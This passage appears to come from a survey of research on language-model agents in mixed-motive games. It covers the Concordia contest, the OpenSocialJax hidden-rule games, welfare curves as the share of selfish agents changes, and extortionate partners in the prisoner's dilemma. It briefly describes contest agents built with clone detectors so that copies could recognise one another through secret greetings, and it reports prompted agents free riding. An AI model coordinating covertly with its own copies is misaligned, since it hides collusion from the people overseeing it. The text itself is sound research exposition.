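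The peers in KAIROS don't affect which answer is correct, so a model that ignored them would keep all of its accuracy. The whole drop in accuracy is therefore avoidable, while a gap in game returns can be partly unavoidable because a constant defector limits what any policy can earn. In Trust-and-Split, a model that ignored the other player would have to bargain without knowing what the coins are worth. The KAIROS peers also follow a script built around each model's own answers. They earn nothing and never react, so the benchmark measures how well a model judges advice but can't test whether it reciprocates.

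## Language-model agents in mixed company: the Concordia contest and OpenSocialJax

Most people who use a language model as an agent don't train it on the task. They give a general-purpose model a prompt that explains the situation. Such an agent has no training population, so when copies of one model meet in a game, they have never played it together or shaped each other's policies. The first term of the gap, R(*f*), can still be the return of a team in which one model fills every seat, but it no longer measures what training achieved. The gap now compares a team of copies with a mixed group.

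A drop from one to the other also needs a different explanation. Self-play agents lose the private conventions they built up in training. Copies of a prompted model start the game without any, though they do share dispositions, since each reads the prompt in much the same way and is about as ready as the others to share or to grab. In mixed company, a model loses partners with its own habits. (Overfitting can still happen by hand, when a developer rewrites a prompt until the agent does well in a set of practice games.)

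### The Concordia contest

Concordia is a text-based simulator. A player writes in plain language what its character attempts, and a program called the game master determines the outcome and describes it. The successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest ran on Concordia in late 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

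The contest had five substrates, each a small story with a dilemma. Friends try to agree on a pub, though each has a favourite and some pubs have closed without notice. Merchants haggle over fruit. Workers decide each day whether to strike. A strike wins higher wages for all if enough workers join, but strikers lose their pay. The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while trying to keep their villagers' support. Contestants on a reality show play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and talk between rounds.

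Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a better one. Teams submitted only the code around the model, which might keep a memory, do calculations or ask the model a series of questions before the agent acted. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. The evaluation then used 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and new background characters, some of whom offered no real chance of cooperation. As in Melting Pot, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority in resident scenarios and the minority in visitor scenarios.

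Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is the lowest result a scenario allows and 1 the highest. This scale is more stable than Melting Pot's, which depends on which agents take part. The average score was 0.426. It came close to 0.9 in one scenario, but the agents did rather poorly in most. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour, or norm enforcement, requires the agent to recognise uncooperative acts and respond with a suitable sanction. Smith and colleagues identify persuasion and norm enforcement as the main weaknesses.

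But five substrates are too few to distinguish finely between skills. The persuasion label applies to every substrate except haggling, so a weakness at persuasion looks much the same in the data as a strength at haggling. The coordination label applies only to the pub story, and the convention-following label only to the reality show. The scores show that agents had more trouble in some stories than in others, but they are weaker evidence about which skill was missing.

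The transcripts suggest a simpler cause, which is that agents lost track of their objectives. Participants also complained that agents' actions often didn't match what they had said in conversation. Smith and colleagues attribute much of this to the underlying model, which was small even by 2024 standards. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the evaluation, so it looks like they had overfitted their agents to the practice scenarios by hand.

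### A different order in the final

The contest ranked entries by Elo, a rating system from chess that turns pairwise wins and losses into one number. The five best entries and the rational agent then played one another.

| Agent | Rank with the organisers' characters | Elo | Rank in the final | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
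| cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

MegaMind went from first place to last, behind the baseline. It had led cgcal by only 24 points, which on the usual Elo scale means coming out ahead 53% of the time. In the final, cgcal's lead of 128 points corresponds to 68%.

MegaMind chose from several "expert" personalities the one best suited to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground among the other players and also considered its own profit. A single final with six agents is weak evidence about whether the more cooperative design works better. Three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth in the final, though all of them agree on the top three.

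The ranking method had more effect on who reached the final. Smith and colleagues recomputed the first-stage rankings with four alternatives to Elo, and the eventual winner came fourth, second, eighth and thirteenth, so it would have missed the top five under two of them.

At least two teams built agents that tried to recognise their own copies, as several leading teams had done in 2023. Secret AIgent included a clone detector so that identical agents could cooperate, and Sherlock changed strategy depending on whether it found fellow Sherlocks. They came 20th and 23rd of 26. Perhaps a small model can't reliably pass a secret greeting in conversation, or perhaps these scenarios gave less reward for treating strangers badly, but we can't tell which from the rankings.

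### Games with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in extended versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. These versions hide some of the rules and change them every episode, so an agent has to work out the game and the other players at the same time.

In OpenCleanup, apples still grow only while the river is clean enough, but cleaning now requires the right tool. The map has four kinds of basic tool, and a player's last two pick-ups, in order, form a combination. Seven of the 16 combinations do something, each to a particular kind of waste, and nine do nothing. The seven effects can fall on the combinations in

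16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600

ways. Dark waste needs three treatments before it turns into clean water, so players with different tools can usefully work together.

In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, one hidden ordering ranks the stages by reward, and another ranks them by how quickly an apple eaten at that stage regrows. These ten orderings allow (3!)¹⁰ = 60,466,176 rule sets. As in the original game, apples do not regrow in a patch once players have eaten all of them.

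Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same rules. Each agent earns reward only from what it eats. The agents can't talk or see one another's scores, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the other players are copies of the same model. After each trial, each agent condenses its notes into a short list of lessons to carry forward.

Each model played in a team of five copies of itself, and five of the models also played together in a mixed group that Guo and colleagues call the arena. Both settings used the same maps, rules and prompts, so only the other players differed.

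### Five copies of one model

The table shows how the teams of copies did in OpenHarvest. "Payoffs known" is the share of hidden payoffs that agents had discovered by the end. The last column is the return divided by the points per apple.

| Model | Payoffs known | Eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16 |
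| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 14 |

Every team exhausted its orchard before the trial ended. DeepSeek's agents knew as much about the payoffs as Opus 5.5's but earned a third less, so ignorance of the payoffs doesn't explain the differences in return. Opus 5.5's agents waited for apples to reach their best stage and kept the orchard alive much longer, though keeping it alive longer added only two or three apples per agent.

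Even that restraint faded. Opus 5.5's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents wrote that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others would strip the patches anyway. The others were copies of the same model and were reaching the same conclusion.

In OpenCleanup, returns jumped after the first trial, once agents had found some working tools. Opus 5.5's teams ate their first apple at step 157 of the first trial, and at around step 47 in later ones. But the cleaning fell to fewer and fewer agents. Guo and colleagues measure this with the effective number of cleaners,

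1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₅²)

where *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of the team's cleaning. Five equal shares give 5, and one agent doing everything gives 1. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, the result is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents were still learning how to make the tools.

A falling number could reflect sensible specialisation, so the total amount of cleaning matters too. Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 maintained both their cleaning and their returns. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free riding. In one GPT-6 Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in a trial without going near the river, while another cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. The first agent understandably concluded that it should stay in the orchard, since agents see only their own apples and its score did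 not show how much its harvest depended on the cleaner.

Testing a team of copies amounts to running Melting Pot's universalization test, in which trained specialists did badly. The prompted copies did much better. Opus 5.5's agents watched which tools the others were using and chose complementary ones. They could divide the work, but they weren't willing enough to do it.

These results are averages over three seeds, each of which provides one map and one set of rules per game. There are tens of millions of possible rule sets, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers before. But because the averages cover only three rule sets per game, small differences between models in the table may well be due to chance. The models also ran with different settings. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran without a reasoning stage because its reasoning was excessively long.

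### One agent of each kind

Opus 5.5's partners in the arena were Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Sol. In OpenCleanup, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 almost stopped cleaning, while Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the work. In one note, Opus 5.5 wrote that another agent "never cleans" and that its own best role was to clear the remaining waste. The river stayed productive, and the mixed group collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except the Opus 5.5 team. But Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

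By the gap, then, Opus 5.5 was the least robust player in the group, and the free riders had negative gaps. This is misleading in the usual way, and regret may tell a different story. To check that the games really were dilemmas, Guo and colleagues had instructed some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in the same position, because without any cleaning there are no apples. If this also holds for Opus 5.5's position in the arena, cleaning was the best available response to its partners and its regret was small. (The other models there did some of the cleaning, so the match isn't exact.)

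In OpenHarvest, the same check showed that a selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the others cooperated. Opus 5.5 accordingly lost its advantage in the arena, where its return fell to the level of the other models and the orchard died as early as it did in their own teams. One agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile." It still picked apples at their best stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. Another had fired at the worst offender with its beam, which sends a player back to a starting point for 12 steps, and noted that this didn't stop the offender.

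The two games differ in what one agent can achieve alone. A single cleaner produces apples and can eat some of them, but a single restrained picker achieves very little because four others take what it leaves.

### Welfare as the selfish share grows

The arena had one Opus 5.5 agent in a group of five, and the team of copies had five. Neither tested whether two or three restrained agents could have saved the orchard. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured the full range of proportions in simpler games, with groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

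Because calling a language model for every move of 256 players would be expensive, Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program that could play the game. The prompt specified either a collective or a selfish attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs per attitude and game. For every mix of attitudes, the researchers drew 200 random groups, each made up of programs from one model, and had each group play 20 rounds.

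In the public goods game, each player has one point per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally, so a player in a group of *n* with *c* contributors earns

2*c*/*n*, plus 1 if it kept its point.

A contributed point always adds 2 to the group's total. The contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4, but less than a hundredth of a point in a group of 256. Willis and colleagues report welfare on a scale from 0, the lowest total the game allows, to 1, the highest.

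In this game, welfare among the Claude and GPT programs collapsed when the share of collective programs dropped to around 40%, probably because even those programs contribute only while enough others do. If players ignored one another, welfare would instead fall in a straight line as free riders replaced contributors. GPT's groups came close to the lowest possible welfare when most of their programs were selfish. Gemini's groups maintained good welfare even when every program was selfish, because its selfish programs contributed more often.

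A hypothetical example shows why such a curve is more informative than a single test. In a group of 100, 45 players always contribute and the rest never do, so welfare is 0.45. If the 45 are replaced by players who contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if at least 40% of the others contributed in the previous round, welfare is still 0.45. Both kinds of contributor would also score a perfect 1 in a team of their own. But with only 35 contributors, welfare is 0.35 if they are unconditional and less than 0.02 if they are conditional, because the conditional contributors all stop after the first round.

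The conditional players have one advantage. Once they stop contributing, everyone earns 1 point per round, whereas the unconditional contributors go on earning 0.7 while the free riders around them earn 1.7. A welfare curve shows where cooperation breaks down and how suddenly, but the individual returns are also needed to see who earns less by sustaining it. Each of Melting Pot's resident and visitor scenarios samples a single point on such a curve.

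In the second game, everyone gets a bonus if at least half the group contributes, and any further contributions are wasted. All three models did best with roughly equal numbers of collective and selfish programs, and groups with more collective programs contributed too much. The third game has a shared stock that shrinks if players take too much. Gemini's programs did well there in groups of four, whatever the mix of collective and selfish programs. In groups of 64, even an entirely collective population reached only half the possible welfare, which tests with four players could not have shown.

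The mix itself may also change over time. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who tended to copy users with higher earnings. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

| Game | Groups of 4: collective share | Welfare | Groups of 64: collective share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Bonus at one half | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
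| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

(The 23% flatters the second game. Total welfare is lowest there when contributors fall just one short of the threshold, so 64 players who never contribute would score 24%.)

Small groups protect cooperation partly by chance. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective users, while a group of 64 almost never will. These all-collective groups may earn enough for others to copy them. The simulation leaves out reputation and communication, and the programs can't revise their strategy during a game. It therefore shows where imitation alone would lead, and doesn't predict what real users will do.

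### Extortionate and generous partners

Partners can also differ in how they share the gains from cooperation. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with two kinds of scripted partner. Both cooperate with a probability that depends on the two players' previous moves. The designer can set these probabilities so that the long-run average scores of the two players always lie on a line. For an extortionate partner the line is

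partner's average − 1 = χ · (agent's average − 1)

with χ greater than 1. Mutual defection pays 1, so whatever the agent gains above that level, the partner gains χ times as much. For a generous partner the line is

3 − partner's average = χ · (3 − agent's average)

Mutual cooperation pays 3, so the generous partner bears the larger part of any shortfall from it.

Jung and colleagues subtract each model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, the difference was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.02 for Olmo 3. Two ordinary instruction-following models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, averaged −0.03. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance.

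The reasoning models had a different weakness. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often treated the current round as the only one, in which case defecting always earns more. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that maximising one round's payoff may not give the highest total. The difference in Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The reminder did not have this effect on Llama.

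This measure counts it as a success when an agent stops cooperating with an extortionate partner, as people tend to do, but stopping doesn't maximize the agent's payoff. With χ = 3, an agent that always cooperates averages 1.91 while its partner averages 3.73. If it refuses, both end up near 1, which is roughly what the reasoning models scored. Giving in is the best response to a script that never changes, and Llama's compliance may have had the lower regret. Refusing increases the agent's payoff only if the partner can learn from it, as the selfish learner did when it trained against the tit-for-tat-like agents of Piche and colleagues.

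Jung and colleagues also varied the make-up of small groups. Five copies of one model played each other in pairs, and in some groups the researchers prompted two of the five to keep cooperating whatever happened. Compared with groups without such partners, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were instruction-following models. A composition curve measured with one model may therefore not hold for another.
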